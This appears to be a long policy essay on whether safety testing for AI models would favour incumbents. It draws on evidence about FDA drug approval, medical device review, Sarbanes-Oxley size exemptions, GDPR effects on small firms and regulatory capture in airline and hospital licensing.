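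Suppose uncertainty about the drug itself is also 1. A newcomer starts with a total uncertainty of 2, while a company with nine approved drugs starts with 1.1. If a year of review provides enough evidence to make σ² equal to 1, the regulator has to study the newcomer's drug for about five months to become as certain as it was about the familiar company's drug on the first day.

A familiar company whose drugs are somewhat more dangerous than average may get approval sooner than an unknown company with the same drug and the same trial results, because the regulator at least knows what to expect. This advantage holds only up to a point, and mainly for drugs that the regulator would approve early.

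Carpenter's model also favours the first companies to treat a disease, which he calls early-entrant protection. Patients with no treatment press the regulator hardest, and most stop once they have a drug that works reasonably well. If a disease affects 100,000 people and the first drug cures 60% of them, approving it satisfies 60,000 people. An equally good second drug satisfies 60% of the remaining 40,000, or 24,000, so the regulator has less reason to hurry. A much better second drug can reverse this. If the first drug cures only 10% and the second cures 90%, the second satisfies 81,000 people. Large companies benefit from early-entrant protection to the extent that they can afford to enter new markets first.

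AIDS activists behaved roughly as the model assumes. They protested at the FDA's headquarters while the agency was reviewing an early AIDS drug. But when they objected to high prices, they chained themselves inside the New York Stock Exchange and did not press the FDA to approve cheaper competitors.

The model leaves out some things that matter for small developers. It assumes that companies submit drugs at a fixed rate, although a company that expects a long review may never apply. It also assumes that the regulator remembers everything. Carpenter suggests that staff turnover could increase the advantage of large companies, because new officials will already have heard of them.

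A related model in Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* suggests that when testing is short, the regulator is more likely to approve bad products from large companies and reject good ones from small companies. When testing is long, the pattern reverses. A brief AI test would be cheaper for a startup, but on this theory it could also block more safe models from startups.

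### What the FDA's review times show

Large drug companies get faster approvals, and familiarity explains much of the difference. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) examined review times for 766 new drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000. After 15 months, the FDA had approved more than 40% of the drugs from companies with the highest sales and only 15% of those from small companies. About one in four drugs from small companies never won approval.

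Earlier studies had looked only at approved drugs. When Carpenter and colleagues also included drugs that had not been approved, the estimated effect of company size grew by more than 250%. For an average company, an increase in yearly sales from $2.1 billion to $5.8 billion was associated with approval two months sooner.

When the researchers also accounted for how many drugs each company had submitted before, the effect of company size fell by about 30%, or by roughly half if they included mergers, which combine two companies' records. Six more past submissions were associated with a review about three months shorter. They concluded that familiarity explained 30% to 55% of large companies' advantage, and that familiarity and early entry together explained up to 70%.

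Political influence explained little of the difference in approval times. Foreign companies, which cannot contribute to American election campaigns, won approval about two months sooner than American ones, and older companies waited longer than younger ones. Lobbying had no consistent effect once the researchers accounted for past submissions. However, they had to use lobbying figures from 1997 and 1998 for the whole period, so they may have missed earlier influence. Companies might also use their influence to shape the rules on trials, long before a drug reaches review.

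The number of past submissions may partly reflect how well a company has learned to write applications. Carpenter and colleagues think the FDA's learning about companies matters more, but a newcomer would be at a disadvantage either way. If newcomers write poor applications, an agency could reduce the disadvantage with advice and clear forms. It would be harder to reduce if officials needed years to decide which companies to trust.

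The evidence for early-entrant protection is less consistent. The tenth drug for a disease took about two months longer to approve than the first, but this difference disappeared when the researchers compared drugs within broad categories such as cancer or heart disease. *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (Zucker, 2010), by Carpenter and his co-authors, attributes the advantage either to regulatory capture or to the way a first drug satisfies patients. The article also reports that the advantage appears to have grown after the 1962 amendments, so stricter approval may have helped the first companies in a market as well as the largest.

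### First-of-a-kind medical devices

Makers of medical devices face the opposite problem, because the FDA takes longer to approve the first device of its kind. Ariel Dora Stern found in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) that the first company to bring a new type of high-risk device to the FDA waited about 7.2 months (34%) longer than those that followed. She estimated that the delay cost at least 7% of the total expense of bringing such a device to market. Small companies were less likely to be first, as one would expect if the delay was harder for them to afford.

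*Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* explains that Stern distinguished uncertainty about the technology from uncertainty about what an application should contain. The second kind seems to have mattered more. Approval times had little to do with how novel a device was, but they fell substantially once the FDA published guidelines for testing that type of device. The first company to apply had in effect helped the FDA work out the test, which benefited its competitors.

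The two findings are compatible. Patients push for the first drug that treats their disease, and the FDA already knows how to run a drug trial. For a new type of device, officials may have to decide what to measure. AI regulators would often face the same problem as device regulators, since they would have to invent tests for new capabilities. Incumbents usually reach those capabilities first, so the burden of being first could fall on them, and smaller developers could reuse the tests. But a startup with an unusual design would have no predecessor whose tests it could reuse.

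In *Regulating the Innovators*, Parker Rogers compared types of medical device for which the FDA had relaxed its requirements with similar types whose requirements had not changed. After the change, more companies entered the affected markets, and the number and quality of new devices rose, especially among small and inexperienced companies. The prices of procedures that used the devices fell. Serious injuries and deaths from defective devices did not measurably increase, and for some types they fell.

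Rogers's results are unusually direct evidence that testing requirements keep small companies out, because he studied what happened when the requirements were lifted. But the FDA chose which devices to deregulate, presumably starting with those it had come to consider safe. Patients can also more easily sue the maker of a device that did not go through full approval, and Rogers suggests that manufacturers responded to this risk by taking more care. The threat of a lawsuit would deter an AI startup less, because the damages from a catastrophe its model helped cause could exceed everything the company owned.

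### Small companies that succeed under strict approval

Small companies are now central to American drug development, which is evidence against the idea that strict approval shuts them out. The Congressional Budget Office reported in 2021 that companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue accounted for more than 70% of the nearly 3,000 drugs in the last stage of trials. Companies with less than $100 million in yearly revenue had developed about a third of the new drugs the FDA had approved since 2009.

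Under a 1992 law, the FDA charges drug companies for reviews and uses the money to hire staff and meet deadlines. The fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.3 million in fiscal year 2025, but the FDA can waive it for the first application from a company with fewer than 500 employees. Carpenter and colleagues found that the advantage of familiarity fell by about half after the law, while the advantage of size barely changed.

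Under the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, a company that develops a drug for a disease affecting fewer than 200,000 Americans can receive a tax credit for its trials and seven years without competition from the same drug for that disease. It also normally pays no application fee. These incentives let a small company start in a market that larger ones may have ignored.

But the fee is a small part of the cost. Researchers estimated that the main trials behind drugs approved in 2015 and 2016 had a median cost of $19 million each, more than six times the cost of the $3 million AI testing package. Small companies can pay for such trials because investors expect a successful drug to earn a great deal under patent. They can also hire contract research organisations to run the trials, so a company with a dozen employees doesn't need its own trial department.

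Many small drug companies take a drug through early trials, then license it to a large company or sell the whole business, without ever planning to sell the drug themselves. Large companies, those with at least $1 billion in yearly revenue, still accounted for more than half of the drugs approved since 2009 and an even larger share of their sales. Strict approval has therefore left small companies room to invent drugs but less room to grow into independent competitors. An AI startup could likewise sell itself to an incumbent that can afford the tests, which would preserve its ideas but not give customers another supplier.

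The success of small biotechnology companies also does not show that the 1962 amendments were harmless to small firms. Genetic engineering created a new kind of drug in the 1970s and 1980s, and universities began to license more of their discoveries to startups. Nobody can observe how many more startups there would have been with cheaper trials.

### How AI differs from drugs

AI products become obsolete much faster than drugs. The approved drugs that Carpenter and colleagues studied spent an average of 25 months in review. A successful drug can survive that delay because its patent keeps competitors out for years afterwards, but a model that waited 25 months would probably be far behind the frontier when it was released.

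Legislators can also compensate drug companies for lost time by extending their patents. European device makers get no such extension. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* describes a model in which three more years of patent protection for the highest-risk devices would raise development effort by about 13%. An extension would do little for an AI developer, since rivals could overtake its model without copying it.

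Companies with short product cycles would also gain the advantage of familiarity sooner. A drug company might need decades to win nine approvals, but an AI company that released four models a year would have nine in little more than two years. A startup that arrived three years after a licensing system began could therefore already face a regulator that knew its competitors well.

Drug regulators usually know what to measure. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of liver damage, which researchers have studied for so long that they can recognise it, estimate how likely it is and describe what happens to the patient. AI regulators have no comparable measure of how much a model helps someone to build a weapon. A small AI developer could spend its money on one test and then learn that the regulator wanted another. Stern's findings suggest that publishing the required tests in advance would help,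 at least until new models made those tests obsolete.

A regulator could instead approve a product on limited evidence and ask for more later. This would spare a startup much of the delay, but the FDA has struggled to get the later studies. Companies had committed to 85 studies for drugs approved in 2008 and had completed only 26 of them five years later, according to research that Carpenter and Ezell cite. Late results would also be of little use for open-weight models.

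The most important difference between drugs and AI models is who gets hurt. A dangerous drug mainly harms the patients who take it, and patients also lose when the FDA keeps a good drug off the market. Peltzman could therefore compare two kinds of loss to the same group. Doctors are a further check because they decide who should take the drug. If a model helps someone release a virus, most of the victims will never have used the model. To prevent that, a regulator could reasonably accept losing more good products than it would to protect willing patients from a dangerous drug. A startup that could not afford the tests would lose just as much, even if there were a stronger reason to require them.

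## Company audits and privacy rules: what size exemptions change

The FDA requires trials from every drug company, however small. American audit law exempts most smaller listed companies from its most expensive requirement, while European privacy law applies to companies of nearly every size. Researchers have measured how both laws affected small firms, and their findings give some idea of what a size exemption in AI law would achieve.

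### The outside audit of financial controls

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(a) requires the managers of every listed company to assess its internal controls, the checks that keep errors and fraud out of its accounts. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to test those controls.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) repeatedly postponed section 404 for companies with a public float (the market value of shares held by outsiders) below $75 million, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted them from the outside audit. Congress later exempted newly listed companies with yearly revenue below a limit, now $1.235 billion, for up to five years. In 2020, the SEC also exempted companies with a float of up to $700 million and revenue below $100 million. That change helped biotechnology firms, which may spend years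 developing a product before they sell anything.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported to Congress in *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) that larger companies pay more to comply with section 404, but smaller ones pay more relative to their size. In a survey that GAO cites, companies with $1 billion to $10 billion in revenue spent $1 million to $1.3 million a year on internal compliance work, and those with more than $10 billion spent about $1.8 million. At those spending levels, the work costs about 0.1% of revenue for a company with $1 billion in revenue and about 0.009% for one with $20 billion.

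GAO also looked at companies that lost their exemption between 2019 and 2023. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost it, and by another $47,000 the year after. After GAO adjusted for revenue, companies without the exemption paid 19% more in audit fees than those with it. GAO's samples had fewer than 100 companies and do not represent the whole market.

The burden was heavier at the start. RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* reproduces median audit fees as a share of revenue for 2004, the first year of the outside audits.

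| Market value of company | No report on controls | Report on controls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $75 million | 0.79% | 1.14% | 0.35 points |
| $75–250 million | 0.35% | 0.56% | 0.21 points |
| $250–500 million | 0.26% | 0.40% | 0.14 points |
| $500–700 million | 0.20% | 0.30% | 0.10 points |
| $700 million–$1 billion | 0.12% | 0.25% | 0.13 points |
| Above $1 billion | 0.07% | 0.13% | 0.06 points |

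The difference was about six times as large for the smallest companies as for the largest. But the companies that filed reports may have differed from the others in ways that also raised their fees.

In *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, Peter Iliev (2010) compared companies just above and just below the $75 million line, which should otherwise be much alike. Some companies might have adjusted their float to avoid the rule, so he used their float in 2002, before the line existed, to predict which side they would be on in 2004. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reports that complying raised audit fees by 86%, or about $528,000 for an average company worth $135 million.

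Researchers disagree about whether these costs later fell. Coates and Srinivasan cite surveys in which total costs dropped by 15% to 40% in the second year and by about another 25% after regulators simplified the audit in 2007. Jenny McCallen and three other accounting professors, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, found less improvement among companies with a float of $25 million to $125 million. From 2004 to 2015, those that had the outside audit paid about 50% more in audit fees than exempt ones. The gap narrowed in 2009 and 2010, then widened when regulators began checking auditors' work on controls more strictly.

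One company director told GAO that auditors spent 3,000 hours testing the company's controls in 2012 and 8,000 hours in 2024, although the auditing standard had not changed since 2007. AI testing could grow in the same way if officials and evaluators came to expect more evidence, even if the law did not change. A developer that crosses a revenue threshold would therefore probably face a sudden rise in costs, which may not fall as it gains experience.

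The rise in costs at a size threshold matters less if the threshold is high. The $528,000 in Iliev's study was about 0.4% of the average company's market value. California's heavier duties for AI developers begin at $500 million in annual revenue. For a developer of that size, the $3 million testing package priced earlier would cost 0.6% of one year's revenue.

### Companies that hold themselves below the line

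An exemption can give a company a reason not to grow. In *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) found that some companies deliberately kept their public float below $75 million.

The article compared exempt companies with slightly larger ones that already had to comply and could not easily become exempt by shrinking, and checked whether the difference between the two groups had changed since 1999–2001, before the law. A 2008 draft, which used 6,946 yearly observations, estimated that the law made exempt companies 8.5 percentage points more likely to be below $75 million a year later.

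Exempt companies with a float of at least $45 million, which were most at risk of crossing the exemption limit, cut their investment by 3.3% of total assets relative to smaller exempt companies. They also became more likely to pay cash to shareholders. Some tactics were only cosmetic. The SEC measured float once a year, at the end of a company's second financial quarter, and exempt companies published more bad news in that quarter, which would hold down the share price. Gao and colleagues could not tell whether managers were protecting shareholders from a wasteful expense or themselves from scrutiny.

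Few companies seem to have done this, and fewer did as time passed. In *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, Dharmapala (2023) collected the float of a much larger set of companies and estimated how many would have been just below the line without the law. From 2003 to 2015, he found 151 more observations between $66 million and $75 million than the 1,121 he expected, an excess of about 13%. Nearly all the excess came before 2010.

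The lack of bunching could mean that the audit was cheap or that avoiding it was expensive. Dharmapala cannot fully separate the two explanations, but he thinks the results cast doubt on claims of a large burden. In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024) used bunching to estimate that a wider set of disclosure and governance rules cost the median listed company 4.1% of its market value. But they found that rising regulatory costs explained only a small part of the fall in the number of listed companies.

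A better-known example comes from France, where many labour laws apply once a company has 50 employees, including duties to set up a works council and a committee on health and safety. Far more French companies have 49 employees than 50. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used data on French companies from 1995 to 2007 to estimate what the laws cost the economy. In their model, more talented managers run larger companies, and the laws work like a tax on companies with 50 or more employees. They estimated the size of that tax from the gap in the distribution of company sizes after 49 employees.

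The estimated cost of the laws to companies was equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. The estimated loss to the economy was 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Part of the loss comes from companies that stop at 49 employees. Companies above that size also hire fewer people than they otherwise would, and some workers become unemployed because wages do not fall enough to offset the extra cost.

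Small companies gained from the French laws, while workers lost most and large companies lost somewhat less, which is the reverse of entrenchment. The laws raised costs for larger competitors and reduced demand for workers, making labour cheaper for companies below the size threshold. A well-designed exemption in AI law could likewise give small developers an advantage over incumbents, though it would also discourage some of them from growing.

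### How an AI developer might respond to a line

A compute threshold would be easier to avoid than a limit on public float, because a company chooses how much computing to use but does not control its share price. A developer that planned to train a model with 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP could stop just short of 10²⁶ and save about $20 million in computing. At the rate of algorithmic progress estimated by Ho and colleagues, better methods would make up the difference in about five weeks. If full testing began at that threshold, many developers would probably stop just below it. This would do little harm to competition, but the public would get models that were nearly as capable without full testing.

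Developers have less reason to avoid a revenue threshold, because the extra sales are worth more to them than the tests cost. Suppose crossing a $500 million revenue threshold costs a developer $4 million a year in tests and audits, and the developer keeps 40 cents of every extra dollar of sales as profit. Holding sales down would pay only if the developer gave up less than $10 million in sales, or 2% of revenue. A company whose revenue doubles every year grows by 2% in about ten days, so few fast-growing startups would hold sales down. A slower-growing company might stay below the threshold for years, as French companies with 49 employees may do.

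If officials measure size on a single day, a company can influence the figure by delaying a sale or publishing bad news. In 2026, the SEC proposed using an average share price over 10 trading days and requiring a company to be above the threshold for two years in a row, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Proposes Rules Simplifying Filer Status Determinations and Increasing Disclosure Accommodations*. The FRONTIER Act's 36-month totals for revenue and spending would also make short delays pointless.

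### What the exemption gives up

Small-firm exemptions usually rest on a comparison of costs and benefits. Bradford, in *Does Size Matter?*, points out that part of the cost of regulation is fixed, while the benefits generally grow with company size. Fraud at a company worth $50 million can cost its shareholders about $50 million, so an expensive audit may not be worthwhile. The argument is weaker for AI, because the harm a model can do depends more on its abilities than on its developer's size.

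It isn't clear how much protection investors lost. According to SEC figures cited by GAO, 4.0% of newly listed exempt companies had to correct a material error in their accounts each year from 2014 to 2016, compared with 2.5% of other exempt companies and 2.7% of companies just large enough to need the outside audit. The new companies' higher rate may therefore reflect their age more than the exemption. McCallen and colleagues found no evidence that the outside audit made accounts more reliable for companies near the size threshold, although Iliev found more cautious accounting among those that had to comply.

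Going without an audit can also cost exempt companies money. GAO cites several studies in which newly listed companies with lighter disclosure duties had to sell their shares for less because investors knew less about them. Some exempt companies have the audit done voluntarily. An insurer or a hospital could similarly want test results from an exempt AI startup before using its model, though the startup could at least choose tests that its customers valued.

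The exemptions did not lead many more companies to go public. Coates and Srinivasan cite research showing that the number of small companies going public fell in 2001, before the law, and did not recover when Congress made the exemption permanent. One explanation is that large companies had become better at getting products to market quickly. Exempting AI startups from tests might achieve equally little if their main problem is the cost of computing or access to customers.

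Allen and Lewis-Western (2025), two accounting researchers, told a House subcommittee that exemptions based on company size are meant to reduce only the direct costs of financial regulation, and that indirect costs can arise at companies of any size. In AI, a delayed release could be an indirect cost, and it may hurt a large company with one important model more than a small company with several.

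The exempt group may soon include most listed companies. In May 2026, the SEC proposed raising the main threshold to $2 billion of public float and exempting every company below it from the outside audit, according to Goodwin Procter's *SEC proposes to simplify filer status for public companies*. Georgiev (2026), a law professor who opposes the plan, calculates that about 1,600 companies would no longer need the audit. The audit would also apply only to companies that have reported to the SEC for at least 60 months. GE Vernova, an energy company with a public float of $144 billion, would be exempt because it separated from General Electric too recently.

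*SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026) reports that accounting firms could lose more than $400 million in fees and are trying to protect them. That is about $250,000 for each of the 1,600 companies, close to the increase that GAO measured. As the GE Vernova example suggests, a large technology company could exploit an exemption for new AI developers by moving its AI work into a new subsidiary and selling it off as a "new" developer, unless the law counted the business's earlier history.

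### European privacy law and the market for web technology

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, has no comparable exemption. Any company that handles Europeans' personal data needs a legal basis, such as consent, and must let people see their data and, in many cases, have it deleted. Companies with fewer than 250 employees are excused from some record-keeping but must meet most of the other duties. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so it can exceed a small company's annual sales, as fines under the AI Act can.

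Websites use outside vendors for services such as advertising and visitor statistics, and many of these vendors collect personal data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the vendors that more than 27,000 popular websites used before and after the GDPR took effect. One week after it did, the websites used 15% fewer vendors for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17%. Most of that increase came from Google's and Facebook's growing shares.

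In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and found much the same. Every vendor lost business, but Google lost relatively less, so its market share rose in advertising and visitor statistics. Websites not subject to the GDPR also cut back on vendors.

Johnson and colleagues found that the overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018. They lasted longer in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely. Part of the initial shock may have been panic, with websites dropping vendors before the deadline and adding them back when few fines followed. If so, a strictly enforced rule could have a more lasting effect.

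A website can be liable for what its vendors do with visitors' data, which gives it a reason to choose a vendor with a large legal department. The same could happen in AI if the law made businesses liable for the models they used. A hospital might choose an incumbent's model over a startup's better one because it trusted the incumbent's tests. Exempting small developers from testing would not prevent this, because the pressure to test would come from their customers.

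### Apps and venture investment

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) uses data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019 to study small software developers. About a third of the available apps left the store around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

Many of the apps that left probably had few users, and developers may have abandoned some of them years before. The fall in new apps is more worrying because nobody can tell in advance which ones will become popular. Janssen and colleagues modeled a market in which developers decide whether to launch an app before they know how well it will do. They estimated that in the long run, the GDPR would reduce both app use and the benefit to users by about a third, not counting any gain in privacy.

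The study has no good comparison group, because developers around the world sell to Europeans through the same store. Google also introduced stricter technical requirements for new apps in August 2018, which could explain part of the decline. Still, the results suggest that a rule without a size exemption can deter very small developers even when it requires nothing like an uplift trial. A testing duty on every open-weight release could similarly deter the thousands of people who publish adapted models, most of whom earn nothing from them.

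*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compares investment deals for young technology companies in the EU and the United States before and after May 2018, when the regulation took effect. In a 2018 version of the study, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the United States, and the average deal was 39.6% smaller.

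The data in that version ended only four months after the GDPR took effect, so some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would enforce it. American tax cuts that began in January 2018 could also have widened the gap. If the effect was real, a startup can lose funding before it has paid for any compliance. The effect on an AI startup below a threshold would depend on how much investors worried about costs it would face only after it had grown. A high threshold should worry them less, because a company that reaches it has usually already succeeded.

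### Why the same cost can favour a generalist

Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker predicted that privacy rules would favour large companies in *Privacy Regulation and Market Structure* (2015), three years before the GDPR took effect. In their model, a large company offers many services and a specialist offers a better version of one. The rule requires each company to get a user's consent, and giving consent takes the user the same time and effort whichever company asks.

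Suppose a generalist offers five free services, each worth 10 points to a user. A specialist offers only one of the five, but its version is worth 13.

1. Without the rule, the user takes four services from the generalist and one from the specialist, for a total of 4 × 10 + 13 = 53 points.
2. The rule makes the user spend 4 points of effort on each company's consent request.
3. Using both companies is now worth 53 − 8 = 45 points.
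4. Using only the generalist is worth 50 − 4 = 46 points, so the user drops the specialist.

The specialist loses its customer even though its product is better and the rule treats both companies alike. Its improvement is worth only 3 points, less than the 4 points of effort needed to give consent, whereas the generalist can spread the same effort over five services. The specialist can survive only if its improvement is worth more than that effort.

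Discounts can soften the effect. A specialist that charged for its service could win the user back with a discount worth slightly more than 1 point, but one that was already free and earned its money from advertising would have no price to cut. Campbell and colleagues therefore expected the harm to be worst in markets where users pay nothing.

In AI, the equivalent of consent would be the work a business does to vet each supplier. Once a bank has checked an incumbent's general-purpose model, it can use the model for programming, translation and customer service without starting again. A startup that offers only a better translation model has to convince the bank that the model is worth a separate review. The startup could cut its price to make up for this, but a developer that gives away its model's weights could not. An exemption from testing would not reduce the bank's work and might increase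 it, because the bank would have no official results to rely on.

### Mid-sized firms and the wider economy

Regulation can burden mid-sized firms more than the smallest ones. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) used data on jobs and wages at American workplaces from 2002 to 2014 to estimate that employers spent an average of 1.34% of their wage bill on staff who dealt with regulation. That share rose with employer size up to about 500 employees, then fell.

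Exemptions are a plausible reason for this pattern. The smallest employers are exempt from many rules, and the largest can spread fixed costs over more workers. But the figures cover only wages, so they leave out fees for outside lawyers and consultants, whom small companies may rely on more. They could also miss some of the time small-company owners spend on paperwork.

AI laws with size thresholds should produce a similar peak. If a law required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to run the $3 million test package every year, a startup below the threshold would pay nothing. A developer that had just crossed it would pay 0.6% of its revenue, and an incumbent with $20 billion would pay 0.015%. That 0.6% would be a small disadvantage for the growing company, but the disadvantage would become serious if the tests cost ten times as much or the threshold were ten times lower.

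Regulation also does not seem to explain the long decline in the rate at which Americans start businesses. Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018), in *Is Regulation to Blame for the Decline in American Entrepreneurship?*, measured federal regulation by counting words such as "shall" and "must" in the rules that applied to each industry. They found little or no sign that industries with more regulation, or faster growth in it, had larger declines in new businesses.

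Word count is a crude measure of cost, since one sentence requiring a clinical trial can cost more than a hundred pages on labelling. An average across whole industries can also hide a single rule that does great harm. The study therefore does not rule out the effects that Iliev or Janssen and colleagues found. It does suggest that the number of rules above a compute or revenue threshold should do little harm to an AI developer approaching it. The developer's prospects depend much more on whether one of those rules requires something as expensive as an uplift trial.

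## Regulatory capture: airlines, hospitals and AI lobbying

Drug reviews and privacy rules can favour large companies even when nobody designed them to. Critics of AI testing often go further and allege regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules to gain that advantage. The economic theory of capture dates from 1971, and airline and hospital licensing are two of its best-known examples.

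### Why an industry might want regulation

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He gave the example of quotas on imported oil, which cost American consumers about $5 billion a year, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the oil industry. He argued that the industry preferred quotas because refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer it attracted. He predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to control entry.

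Stigler's main statistical test used the weight limits that every state set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to them. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more and so competed with the railway. Across the states, he found higher weight limits where farmers owned more trucks, where railway journeys were longer (trucks competed mainly on short ones) and where the roads were better.

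The first two results fit a contest between farmers and railways. The third fits a public-interest explanation equally well, because heavy trucks damage poor roads. Statistics like these can show who gained from a rule but not who caused it.

Stigler also noticed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they used each day, and the largest only 3.8%. The size exemptions in American AI laws fit this part of his theory better than the part about blocking entry.

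A rule can also favour incumbents by exempting what they already do. Coglianese, in *Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, points out that any such "grandfather clause" raises newcomers' relative costs. The EU's AI Act has a temporary version, giving older models an extra two years to comply.

### A stricter test

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that scholars and journalists diagnose capture too easily. They ask anyone who alleges it to show three things:

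1. What the public interest required, stated clearly enough that evidence could prove the statement wrong.
2. That the policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's.
3. That the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

In 1892, the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president against trying to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, because it would come to see things the railways' way. Scholars have quoted his letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one observer with a stake in the outcome expected.

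They are equally wary of inferring intent from results. One of their examples is Thomas's finding, discussed earlier, that drug regulation hurt small companies most. This is evidence of entrenchment, but it does not show that large drug companies arranged it. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* adds that laziness, short-sightedness and incompetence can also produce policies that favour one group over another.

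The first step is difficult too. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the laws Congress has passed as one measure of the public interest. This measure works when an agency strays from its instructions, but it is less useful when companies are lobbying over what the law should be, as they are with AI.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish two kinds of capture that call for opposite remedies. In entry-barrier capture, the kind Stigler had in mind, companies obtain rules that keep rivals out. In what they call corrosive capture, companies weaken rules that would have protected the public. Repealing the rules may be the best answer to severe entry-barrier capture, but in a case of corrosive capture it would remove whatever protection was left.

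### Forty years without a new trunk airline

In 1938, Congress gave what became the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) control over entry to interstate air travel. There were then 16 trunk airlines, the carriers that flew the main routes, according to FindLaw (1998). A newcomer had to show that "public convenience and necessity" required its service. The Board had admitted no new trunk airlines when Stigler wrote in 1971, and it admitted none before Congress deregulated the industry in 1978, though it did let smaller airlines serve minor routes.

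A Senate subcommittee chaired by Edward Kennedy found that between 1950 and 1974, the Civil Aeronautics Board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to enter scheduled domestic service and approved none of them.

Airlines that flew within a single state did not need the Board's permission, so investigators could compare their fares with regulated ones. In the mid-1970s, the 338-mile flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco cost $18.75, or 5.5 cents a mile. The 399-mile flight from Boston to Washington, which the Board regulated, cost $41.67, or 10.4 cents a mile. California's good weather and heavy traffic may explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

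The airline case therefore fits the first two steps of the test well. The 1938 law required the Board to encourage competition as far as a sound air system needed it, but the Board allowed much less. On the third step, the airlines had lobbied for the 1938 law, and most of the large ones later opposed deregulation. In 1975, a Justice Department official told the Senate that regulatory agencies had generally used their discretion to favour the companies they regulated.

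Even so, Carpenter and Moss say that proof the airlines caused the Board's policy is "elusive", although they think this is probably the American case closest to meeting their test. Congress had its own reasons for protecting a young industry in 1938. The Board also changed course more readily than a fully captured agency would have. After Kennedy's hearings, the Board's own review committee recommended deregulation, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation*.

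### Hospitals and certificates of need

About two-thirds of American states still require hospitals to get a certificate of need for some kinds of expansion. A company that wants to open a surgery centre or add hospital beds must persuade officials that the area needs them, and in many states existing hospitals can formally object. Legislators hoped to save money by preventing wasteful building. Congress pushed states to adopt these laws in 1974 and withdrew its support in 1986.

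Stratmann and Koopman (2016) found that states with certificate-of-need laws had about 30% fewer hospitals per person, and that states whose laws covered outpatient surgery centres had 14% fewer of them. These are correlations, and states that kept their laws may differ from the others in ways that also affect the number of hospitals.

Studies with better comparison groups give mixed results. Chiu (2021) compared neighbouring counties across state borders when certificate laws were spreading, and found that heart attack deaths rose by 6% to 10% within three years of a law's adoption. Polsky and colleagues (2014) studied home nursing care, also using markets that cross state borders. In data on about 4.5 million hospital discharges from 2006, patients in states with certificate laws used home care less, but their readmission rates and Medicare spending were similar.

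After Pennsylvania dropped its certificate-of-need law in 1996, more hospitals began to offer heart surgery. Cutler, Huckman and Kolstad (2010) found that this moved patients to better surgeons, but that the cost of the new programmes roughly cancelled out the benefit. Conover and Sloan (1998) found no surge in spending in states that repealed their laws. They also found that long-standing laws were associated with 5% lower spending on acute hospital care, but with no significant reduction in overall health spending.

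Certificate-of-need laws restrict entry and have largely failed to control total costs, but the harm to patients seems to vary by service. The evidence that these laws work against the public interest is therefore weaker than it is for airline regulation. The evidence of industry intent is fairly good, because hospital associations campaigned for the laws before Congress required them. But health planners and some insurers also wanted them, so it is hard to say how much the hospitals' support mattered.

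### What a safety test does not ask

When regulators licensed airlines and hospitals, they considered whether the market needed another supplier. An incumbent could oppose a newcomer by arguing that it would take away customers, and the newcomer could not overcome that objection by spending money. A test for dangerous capabilities assesses the model, so a startup with a safe model and $3 million for the testing package priced earlier can pass regardless of how many competitors it has.

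Before the *Airline Deregulation Act of 1978*, a new U.S. airline needed the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) to find that the public needed its service and the Federal Aviation Administration to certify that it was safe to fly. The act left prices and services to competition, but airlines still needed a safety certificate. People Express and other new airlines soon entered the market, so although safety certification cost them money, it was not what had kept newcomers out for the previous forty years.

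A safety test could become a test of need if it also weighed a model's benefits, as the FRONTIER Act would require IVOs to do for very large developers. If four similar models were already on sale, a fifth might appear to add little benefit, and its developer could fail the test for much the same reason as an applicant to the CAB. Legislators who extended the requirement to smaller developers could tell evaluators to ignore how many similar products exist, and could give rivals no right to object.

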